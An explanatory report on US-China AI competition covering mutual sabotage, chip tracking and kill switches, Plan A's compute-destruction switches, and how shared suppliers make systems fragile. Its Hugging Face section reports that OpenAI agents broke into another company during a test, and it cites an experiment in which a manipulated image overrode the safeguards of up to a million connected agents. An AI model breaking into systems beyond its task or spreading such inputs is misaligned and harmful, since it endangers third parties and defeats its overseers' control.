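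Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual sabotage requires security good enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but poor enough for rival states to see each other's progress and disrupt it. Delaney accepts this logic and suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. Few governments or companies seem likely to agree to this. A weakness left open for Beijing might also let in criminals, and the companies want to protect their models from competitors anyway.

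#### Sparing a state that holds back

A threat works only if the target expects to be safer when it complies. If a rival were as likely to attack a state that held back as one that raced, the threat would give the state no reason to hold back. Suppose, in Gan's example, that sabotage reduces a state's payoff to 1.0 whether or not it was racing, and that its rival would stop 40 percent of breakouts. Restraint is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival attacks a restrained state by mistake is at most 12 percent.

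A rival that sabotages others while building superintelligence itself would offer no such safety. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China behaved this way, but thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI if it was worried enough to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers in both governments already believe in it. An official who did not might take a routine training run too far.

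Mazarr would rather the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment in AI and stronger defences, much like the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller propose. This is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable, because these measures would strengthen them.

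### Does the threat help an agreement or replace it?

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to agreement. Cautious rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and states have little reason to build inspection systems quickly. If both governments feared sabotage, each would have reason to prove that its data centres were harmless. That pressure might lead a reluctant state to negotiate.

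The threat would also make inspections more dangerous for the host. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, governments would be very reluctant to admit inspectors from a country that openly prepares to sabotage data centres. Threats of sabotage could thus increase the demand for inspections while making them harder to agree on.

It is also unclear whether MAIM would make the world safer while the two sides negotiated. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under both mutual sabotage and an all-out American national project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium under mutual sabotage, compared with high under the national project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or a race was more likely to lead to nuclear war. Deterrence would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but governments might spend that time training systems to watch and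 outmanoeuvre their rivals, and this training could encourage AI to seek power.

Sabotage looks more useful for enforcing an existing agreement. The parties would have settled what counts as a violation and arranged to look for it, which would remove much of the uncertainty about red lines and evidence. The delay caused by sabotage would also be more valuable. In Gan's example, cooperation ends eight months earlier if the leader needs two months to restart its programme. If the leader could respond to a breakout by delaying the cheater for two months, it could recover that time. This assumes that the sabotage is ready, works every time and does not start a wider conflict.

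The threat of sabotage can therefore support an agreement, but the case that it would produce one is much weaker. If it replaced an agreement, it would probably work only temporarily, because each side would keep improving its defences and its algorithms until only the most dangerous forms of attack still worked. The two sides could try to avoid this by agreeing in advance how each could destroy the other's computing power, but the means of doing so would then have to remain in place.

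## What happens when each side can switch off the other's computers?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on sabotage that the target tries to prevent, whereas control measures build the means of tracking, limiting or disabling computers into their design. Some control measures are one-sided, such as a tracking feature that the United States requires in chips it sells abroad. Others would be mutual, with each government agreeing to let its rival shut down some of its data centres. The technology may be nearly the same, but a one-sided measure gives the other country nothing in return.

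### When only one side has control

An export ban is the simplest one-sided control. Smugglers can get around it by buying chips where sales are legal and shipping them to the banned country, so some American lawmakers want exported chips to report their location.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If a company says its chip is in Singapore but the chip is really in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore will take at least 45 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer without copying the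 key.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100 chips. The check gives a chip's region rather than its address. It can't locate a chip that a smuggler keeps offline, though the missing replies would be suspicious, and it can't reveal who is using a chip over the internet.

#### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to verify that the chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1.

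Besides timed signals, or "pings", the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows regular audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the draft calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits, so a smuggler might move the chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal background, but the worry about predictable audits is reasonable. The draft also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

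The bill was close to passing in late 2026. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that spying allegations involving Nvidia were likely to help it and two other bills on China's access to AI chips. On 8 December, negotiators published the text of the annual defence bill, which included all three. Both chambers of Congress still had to vote on it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

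In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He says Nvidia never put this in writing. The H100 demonstration makes his account plausible, though building a system that can withstand determined smugglers is much harder than building a demonstration.

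Another objection, raised in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, is that location checks could give hackers new ways into the chips and the systems that depend on them. Supporters reply that the bill rules out the most dangerous features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes one clause as a prohibition on kill switches, which disable a chip on command. But the quoted words only bar anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch. They would not by themselves stop a company from adding one, or a later Congress from requiring it.

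#### Why a safeguard looks like a weapon to the buyer

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way to get in or take control. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and later said they had no kill switches or spyware either.

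Nvidia may well be telling the truth, but a buyer would struggle to confirm that. An AI chip has billions of transistors, and its maker can change its behaviour with a software update. A location check needs a secret key that the owner can't read and a connection to a server that someone else trusts. Remote shutdown could use the same key and connection, with an added instruction to stop. Even if Chinese engineers found no such instruction today, a later update could add one.

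The seller's good intentions do not remove this risk, because a later government could use the feature differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chips are worth 10 a year more to China than Chinese ones, and that China would lose 200 if they were suddenly shut down in a crisis. China should then switch to its own chips if it sees more than a 5 percent chance of a shutdown each year. If greater dependence on American chips raises the loss to 500, the threshold falls to 2 percent. Tracking could therefore encourage China to build up its own chip industry, which would weaken American control in the long run.

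Some kill-switch designs are more threatening than others. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip with an "operating license", which would not run without authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The owner of a chip with an ordinary kill switch might block the stop command by cutting the connection, but doing so to a licensed chip would eventually stop it. This makes the control harder to evade, but a broken cable could also stop the chip, just as a hostile order would.

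Tracking can still help the two sides reach an agreement. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats knowing where AI hardware is as essential to restricting it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that China can't prove to Washington that it has no secret project if smuggling leaves even the Chinese government unsure where the country's chips are. For this purpose, he says, it matters more that China knows where the chips are than that the United States does. A tracking system that reported to both governments would serve an agreement better than one that reported only to the seller.

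### How Plan A gives each side a switch

The AI Futures Project published its Plan A in July 2026, a detailed scenario of a US-Chinese deal that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the two governments would take control of the chips. They would order the few companies that design and make advanced chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to the factories. They would then use sales records and the size of large data centres to locate existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of them. Finally, they would move these chips to licensed sites where each side could inspect the other's work. The group expects a secret project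 with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo says that until then, inspectors could visit data centres and check by hand that the chips were cold and switched off. This would be very costly because the chips could not serve customers.

Under the deal, companies would publish their research, and governments would restrict new algorithms while letting the number of chips keep growing. The extra chips can support the economy and run AI designs that are less efficient but easier to understand. However, they also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal failed in 2033.

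The plan's answer is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD). If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres that the other had built since it began, which would return both to roughly their earlier position. Kokotajlo recommends two methods together:

- American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States.
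- The United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, while China would build in a country within American reach, such as Canada.

Each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. Engineers might secretly disable the check for "continue" messages, but they could not hide a building from troops. If the rival's troops arrived, the staff would probably destroy their chips to stop the rival from taking them. Kokotajlo thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres near Washington.

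Canada or Mongolia might refuse to host the data centres, or might want a say in what happens on its territory. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that a host would gain money, access to information and perhaps a share of the data centres. A host would also gain power, because it could destroy the data centres itself. Friedman objects that the plan treats these countries as convenient locations and not as states with their own interests.

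### Rules that need no order from a rival

Aarne and Petrie propose secure processors, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, that would limit what chips can do without letting a rival government switch them off. Each processor would check every job against agreed rules, and a protective casing would make the processor hard to tamper with. If the rules capped the size of training runs, the processor would block a larger run even if nobody in the rival country had noticed the attempt. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could later change the rules without replacing the chips, if all of them signed the new version.

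These devices differ most in who can stop a chip and in what happens when a connection fails:

| Device | Who can stop the chip | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Nobody, if it has no hidden functions | The chip runs, but its location is uncertain |
| Operating licence | Whoever issues the licence | The chip stops when the licence expires |
| "Continue" messages | The rival government | The chip stops |
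| Flexible guarantee | Nobody alone, though the agreed rules block some jobs | The chip can keep running under the last agreed rules |

Flexible guarantees are harder to use for blackmail, because a government that wanted a trade concession could not threaten to withhold a code. But negotiators would have to describe forbidden work precisely enough for a processor to detect it. If every party had to sign a change, any one of them could keep an outdated rule in force. The guarantees also would not punish a country that had found a way around them, and they would slow its rival's response.

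### How much faster a race would be after a collapse

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A could make a failed deal much more dangerous than no deal. By the plan's figures, the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster.

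Each tenfold increase would make the explosion five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two such steps, so an explosion that began in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 there would have been four steps, making it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks if it began in 2033 and less than a day if it began in 2040. A cheater could also start using forbidden algorithms at once, because companies would have published them.

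These numbers depend heavily on how much extra compute helps. In Gan's model of a pause, four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. By that rule, a year's progress would take about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that some work, such as an experiment that takes a week to give a result, can't go faster however many chips are available. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress would fit into a day. But even the slower estimate leaves very little time for two governments to agree on what is happening.

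How much the added speed matters also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Davidson notes that if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little danger. The added danger is much greater if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion.

He therefore leans towards limiting new data centres and chip factories first, and letting algorithms improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas persuading them to destroy chips they already had would be hard. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, and *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the AI Futures Project, says a version based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo prefers the original mainly because people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds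 of AI are more likely than larger versions of current ones to escape control.

### Would the threat work in time?

MACD can prevent a breakout only if the other side detects it, reaches the computers quickly and is willing to destroy them. Davidson has doubts about each of these conditions.

A few days' delay in detection might be too long if the whole explosion took two weeks. The cheater could copy its model weights to another site before losing its data centres, and would then begin the next race with a large lead. It might also use millions of AIs to search for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Kokotajlo expects the public research logs to make detection very fast, because rival companies and governments would read them as they appeared. This argument is strong for a company that openly starts something dangerous, but weaker for a government that has learned to falsify the logs.

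Destroying the computers might also take too long. A cheater could secretly disable the check for "continue" messages, interfere with its rival's military operations and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own sites. The arrangement becomes more complicated if a third power catches up. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, America would need China's help to stop a European breakout completely.

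Davidson worries most that governments might lack the will to punish a cheater. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, and under MACD it could also stop a government from destroying a cheater's data centres, since it would probably lose its own in return.

Suppose that a rival's breakout would do a government 100 units of harm if it ended in disaster, and that using the switch would prevent the disaster but do the government 20 units of harm. The government should use the switch if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 20 percent. As the economy comes to depend more on AI, the harm from using the switch might rise to 60 units, and the government would then have to think the chance was above 60 percent. If the rival had also copied its model weights elsewhere, so that the switch would prevent only half of disasters, the government should not use it even if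 it was certain of disaster. The extra chips would thus increase the danger of a breakout and make the threat to use the switch less believable.

Davidson thinks stopping a cheater could cause enormous damage. A cheater with working chip factories and a large robot workforce could soon replace its data centres, so its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too. In Plan A's scenario, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

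China would also end up further behind. In the scenario's 2040 figures, it has more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the stored chips that MACD does not threaten. Punishing an American breakout would therefore do China great harm and leave it in a worse position in the race that followed.

Kokotajlo replies that using the switch is meant to hurt the country that uses it. Otherwise, governments might destroy each other's data centres over tariffs. He wants them to use it only to stop something they fear more than that harm. He accepts that one country might go ahead with superintelligence while the others were too unsure of the danger to respond. But he thinks this would be safer than today's race, because researchers would have had several more years to work on safety, and countries that were really frightened would have acted.

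This defence depends on governments judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo's biggest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI system, in which case nobody may want to use the switch. His argument that the deal would be an improvement even if it collapsed is more convincing for an early collapse than for a late one, when the race would be much faster.

### Disputes and misuse of the switch

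The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for explaining how the two sides could destroy each other's computers but not how they would settle an ordinary disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on an AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they shout at and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

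The critic argues that this leaves too much to raw power. International agreements usually limit what states can threaten each other over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to do. Governments would hesitate to make their economies so vulnerable without knowing what would happen before anyone used the switch. A procedure acceptable to both sides would also be hard to design, since neither would want other countries to cast the deciding vote.

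A co-author of the plan replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that even without one, openness about research combined with MACD would be a significant improvement on the present. Kokotajlo says in the interview that most disputes would lead to normal diplomatic pressure, such as tariffs, because neither side would destroy so much over a moderate risk. Leaders may behave that way, but the objection that they might refuse to sign remains. The outside arbitration and fixed withdrawal periods that Friedman prefers seem more practical, because both could delay a confrontation without requiring the two sides to agree on every danger in advance.

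Either country could also use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic suggests that China might use it if the American economy depended on AI chips more than China's did, since destroying both countries' data centres would then hurt the United States more. Chinese leaders might in turn fear that an unstable American president would use it. The figures on stored chips also give them reason to worry, because the United States would have a much larger share of the chips that survived.

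Kokotajlo's reply about tariffs applies here too, because a government would hurt itself badly by using the switch for a minor gain. But this is less reassuring in a war over Taiwan, when both governments might already be accepting huge losses. Friedman expects vulnerable data centres to encourage pre-emptive attacks, seizure and sabotage in a crisis. Each side would know it might lose its chips within hours, and might try to use or protect them first.

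### The risk of a mistake

Even if neither government wanted to misuse its switch, one of them might use it by mistake. A faulty sensor could report a breakout, or hackers could imitate one. Suppose that each of the two switches has a 1 percent chance of mistaken use each year, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in ten years is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

The 1 percent is invented, and nobody has any experience from which to estimate the real risk. But the example shows how a small yearly risk builds up over an agreement that has to last a decade. If Canada and Mongolia also each had a switch with the same risk, the ten-year risk would rise to about 33 percent. To keep the ten-year risk from two switches below 5 percent, each would need a yearly chance of mistaken use of about one in 400. The damage would probably spread beyond one country, because a government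 whose data centres had just stopped working would have a strong reason to retaliate.

The switches might still be worth the risk. If a mistake would do 20 units of harm and an AI disaster 100, an 18 percent chance of a mistake does 3.6 units of harm on average, so the switches would be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of disaster by more than 3.6 percentage points. The case for them is much weaker if a mistake could lead to a war, or if the companies and hospitals that rely on the chips have no replacement.

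Engineers could reduce some of the risk by letting chips run for a while after the last "continue" message. If the chips could run for a week, a network fault repaired within that time would do no harm. But a cheater could also keep using its chips for that week, which Davidson estimates would be about half the length of an intelligence explosion in 2033 and far longer than an entire one in 2040.

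Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually decide when to destroy the data centres, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable and avoid the days leaders might spend arguing. But it would also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm, and it would conflict with both governments' stated wish to keep AI under human control.

It would be safer to require two separate warning systems to agree before anyone could use a switch. If each system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year and their errors were independent, the ten-year risk from both countries' switches would fall from 18 percent to at most 0.2 percent. If each system detected 90 percent of real breakouts in time, the two together would confirm 81 percent, still far above the 32 percent needed for deterrence in Gan's example. These figures would not hold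 if both systems used the same sensors or software, because one fault could trigger both alarms.

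## How do mutual hacking and control make shared systems fragile?

Systemic fragility is the tendency of one failure to disable many services at once because they depend on the same component. For example, banks, hospitals and AI laboratories that rely on the same supplier can fail together. Rival states can add to this fragility by keeping hidden ways into shared components, and fear of a rival's hackers can push companies to change those components in a hurry.

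### Why a shared platform fails differently

Suppose ten services each run on a separate platform, and each platform independently has a 5 percent chance of failing each year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the services move to a single platform with the same 5 percent risk, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten fail in a given year. In both cases, an average of half a service fails per year.

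The shared platform also has more years without any failure. The chance that at least one service fails in a given year is 5 percent on the shared platform, compared with 40 percent on separate platforms. A manager who looked only at the last few years could easily conclude that sharing had made the services more reliable.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the harm grows as more services fail. If one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to another, but not if every hospital in the city has the same problem. Suppose the harm is the square of the number of failed services, so that one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten do 100. The average harm is then about 0.7 units a year with separate platforms and 5 with a shared one. The shared platform would need a yearly failure risk of about 0.7 percent to be equally safe. A large supplier with good engineers might achieve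 that, so sharing isn't always a mistake.

Hidden access makes it harder. If intruders keep four secret ways into the platform, and each has a 5 percent chance a year of theft, accident or misuse, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 percent.

If two governments each hold two of these tools, each can count only its own and will estimate the risk at just under 10 percent. The figures are invented, and the risks may not be independent, since a thief who gets into one agency's files could take all its tools at once. But on a shared platform, any one of the four tools could affect all ten services.

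### How concentrated is AI?

AI depends on a few suppliers at several levels, though the United States and China do not share all of them:

| Part of the supply chain | Where it is concentrated | How far the rivals share it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia designs most AI chips used outside China | Partly, as China also has many Nvidia chips |
| Chip making | TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells | Partly, because of export controls |
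| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in most of the world, and Alibaba and Huawei are among the leaders in China | Mostly separate |
| Model repositories | Hugging Face hosts a very large share of openly published models | Developers from both countries publish there |
| Grid equipment | Few factories make the largest transformers, and delivery can take years | American data centres use many Chinese parts |

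These suppliers could fail in different ways. A cloud outage can stop customers' services within minutes. If a chip factory stopped, existing data centres would keep running and a shortage would build up over months. A damaged transformer might affect only one site, but the owner could wait a long time for a replacement.

The models are another point of concentration. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes AI systems as part of a network of nodes (such as people, organisations or AI agents) and the connections between them. Because frontier models are so expensive to train, a small number may power most AI agents. Those agents would then share weaknesses, even if different companies sold them for different purposes.

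Faults can also spread from one agent to another. The report cites an experiment in which a single manipulated image could override the safeguards of up to a million connected agents, as each infected agent passed it on in ordinary exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, it would reach a million in 20 steps. Real agents will often have different safeguards and fewer connections, so the spread might be slower or stop early. But testing a single agent would not reveal this danger.

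#### The CrowdStrike failure

An accident in 2024 showed the risk of concentration, where many organizations depend on one supplier. On 19 July, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Airlines still cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

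No state or hacker caused this failure. It did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people depended on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes a similar point about power grids, where the line whose loss is most likely to bring down the network may not be the largest or the most heavily loaded. A supplier's customer count or market share can therefore understate how much depends on it.

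#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another American company, during a test that went wrong. This was not interstate hacking either, but the response showed how closely American and Chinese AI are connected. Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Hugging Face first asked American models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker using them. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

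Two months later, American agencies accused Z.ai and other companies of copying American models. Sherman accepts that a Chinese model could contain a hidden flaw, but argues that a ban on such models would have deprived an American company of a tool it needed in an emergency.

This dependence was fairly safe, since a company that has downloaded an open model can keep running it on its own computers even if the developer's government objects. The repository is a more worrying shared component, because an attacker who secretly altered popular files there could reach users in both countries. This risk is an inference about what a different intruder could do. OpenAI's agents were looking for information about their tests, and nothing in Sherman's account suggests that they tampered with models that other people downloaded.

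### How rivalry adds to the danger

When systems are this concentrated, hacking and the fear of it can cause failures in several ways. Investigators have documented parts of each, but hacking between the United States and China is not publicly known to have disabled a major AI platform.

#### Stockpiled flaws that escape

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to its maker, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign networks. EternalBlue, a tool that investigators trace to the NSA, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency knew about the flaw for several years before Microsoft did. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen hacking tools in 2016 and released EternalBlue in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

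In May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers within days and caused losses of up to $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, hit Ukrainian ministries, banks and electricity companies, then spread to several other countries. Western governments blamed Russia, although the program also hit Russian companies.

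Every step from the secret stockpiling of the EternalBlue exploit to worldwide damage is documented. EternalBlue was not the only cause, since NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords and first reached many victims through a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software. Slow patching made both WannaCry and NotPetya worse. It is reasonable to infer that a similar leak could stop AI data centres, because they run much of the same software as everyone else.

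AI could make such stockpiles much larger. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, used in a programme to help defenders, found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also cites a report that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the agency could use it against networks in countries such as China and Iran. If governments kept 40 secret ways into a platform instead of four, each with the same 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft, accident or misuse in a year would be 87 percent. However, defenders with similar models would also find and close some of these ways in.

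#### Official access that an intruder uses

American law requires telephone companies to be able to tap a customer's calls when a court orders it. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to China, had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. China has denied involvement.

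Public evidence does not show whether the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or reached those systems after breaking in elsewhere. Either way, a system designed for one government's lawful use became valuable to its rival. The hackers stole information but did not cause an outage, so the case does not show that official access can also make a system fail.

A thief who hacked a device that monitors a data centre for an AI agreement could get information, but one who hacked a rival state's off switch for the data centre's chips could shut them down. No such switch exists yet, but engineers would have to protect it from third parties as well as from the two governments. Salt Typhoon's success against large, experienced companies suggests that this would be difficult.

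#### Hidden access in civilian networks

Pre-positioning can make a network less safe even if the government responsible never orders an attack. Criminals might find the same weakness, or buy a stolen password that still works because the intruders avoided drawing attention to it. The intruders might also break something by accident while hiding their tracks. American agencies have confirmed Volt Typhoon's access to energy, water and communications networks but have not reported any such accident, so the added risk is an inference.

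Hackers have disrupted civilian equipment in other conflicts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, Adam Segal describes a November 2026 attack that reset the temperatures of hundreds of supermarket refrigerators in France and spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros. French authorities attributed it to Iran. The attack shows that a state may be willing to damage ordinary businesses, but it does not show that the hackers had had access to the systems for years.

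AI data centres depend on many of the networks that Volt Typhoon had access to. Backup generators could keep a data centre running through a short power cut, but a long power cut could affect every company with computers in the region, including those with excellent security.

Automated attacks may also hit the wrong target. Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity researcher, warns in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that an AI agent sent to steal data from one organisation could unexpectedly attack its cloud provider or software supplier. A limited spying operation might then disrupt thousands of other customers, possibly including some in the country that launched it.

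#### Hurried repairs

A patch, or software fix, can also cause a failure. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 flaws in a single evaluation with Mythos. Nguyen writes in *Scaling Intelligence* that this work would have taken elite researchers years. Companies built their patching procedures when people found flaws much more slowly. Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November 2026 security update addressed 1,252 flaws, and that security teams had to weigh the risk of hackers exploiting each flaw against the risk of its fix disrupting other software.

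Even when each fix is very reliable, the risks of installing many of them add up. If an organisation installed 1,252 fixes and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one outage would be about 12 percent. Few organisations use all the affected products, and most fixes are probably safer than that. But waiting is dangerous too, because hackers can study a patch to work out which flaw it closes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Google has found hackers using AI for this. WannaCry had already hit organisations that had left a published fix uninstalled.

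A series of American outages in November 2026 drew attention to this problem. The timeline in ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and the account by Grantham-Philips and colleagues give these causes:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A defect in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New fibre-optic cables flooded an older system with data |
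| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An unspecified "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | NSA | Scheduled maintenance |

The FAA's failure stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, and JPMorgan's failure delayed transactions at several other large banks. These incidents are good evidence that one organisation's failure can spread to many others.

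The outages are much weaker evidence that AI or foreign hackers caused them. The White House said in *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) that it saw no sign of a coordinated attack, state involvement or any other hostile actor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called them separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Segal also found that the public evidence pointed to unconnected events.

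Clayton linked one outage to flaws that AI had helped to find. In October, researchers had reported serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and Clayton said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks made a similar connection. The FAA's problem began with replacing copper wires and was unrelated to flaws found by AI. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or AI agents, but did not say what the original network fix was for.

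The officials' account is plausible but incomplete. In the same ABC News report, Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained the outages. Officials also gave different explanations at first. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, recalls that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on television that AI might be responsible. He later told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that adversaries were not responsible.

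The connection to rivalry between states is weaker still. Organisations hurry to install patches because they fear both foreign hackers and criminals, and the researchers who find the flaws often work for companies with no part in the rivalry. Hidden Chinese or American intrusions might add to the pressure to patch quickly, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Can shared dependence protect both sides?

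A state has less reason to attack a platform that it needs itself. If disabling a cloud provider would bring a government 10 units of benefit but do 12 units of harm to its own economy, it will leave the provider alone. By this reasoning, a world in which American and Chinese companies rely on the same chip factories and software may be safer than one in which each country can damage the other's suppliers without hurting itself.

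This protection has limits. Criminals and smaller states may have much less to lose, and deterrence would not have stopped CrowdStrike's accident. The protection would also be weaker in a war over Taiwan, for the same reason as with rival-held switches. NotPetya also suggests that states do not always foresee the damage to themselves. Direct evidence that states have held back for fear of such damage is hard to find, because a government that decides against an attack rarely says so or explains why.

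Intrusions can also lead to repairs. James Lindsay argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* that closing software flaws is worth a delayed flight or a few hours without online banking, because hackers could have used those flaws to do far more harm. He adds that by some measures, ransomware and other destructive attacks had fallen in recent months, even as AI exposed more flaws. If this continues, November's outages may turn out to be a side effect of moving to safer software.

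Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it is better at detecting patterns than at deceiving people. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents, which took 17,600 actions in four days, partly because they were conspicuous. But Maschmeyer also sees a danger in better defences. Hackers who expect to lose their methods as soon as a defender sees them might attack less often and save everything for one massive attack, which would be more damaging and harder for them to control.

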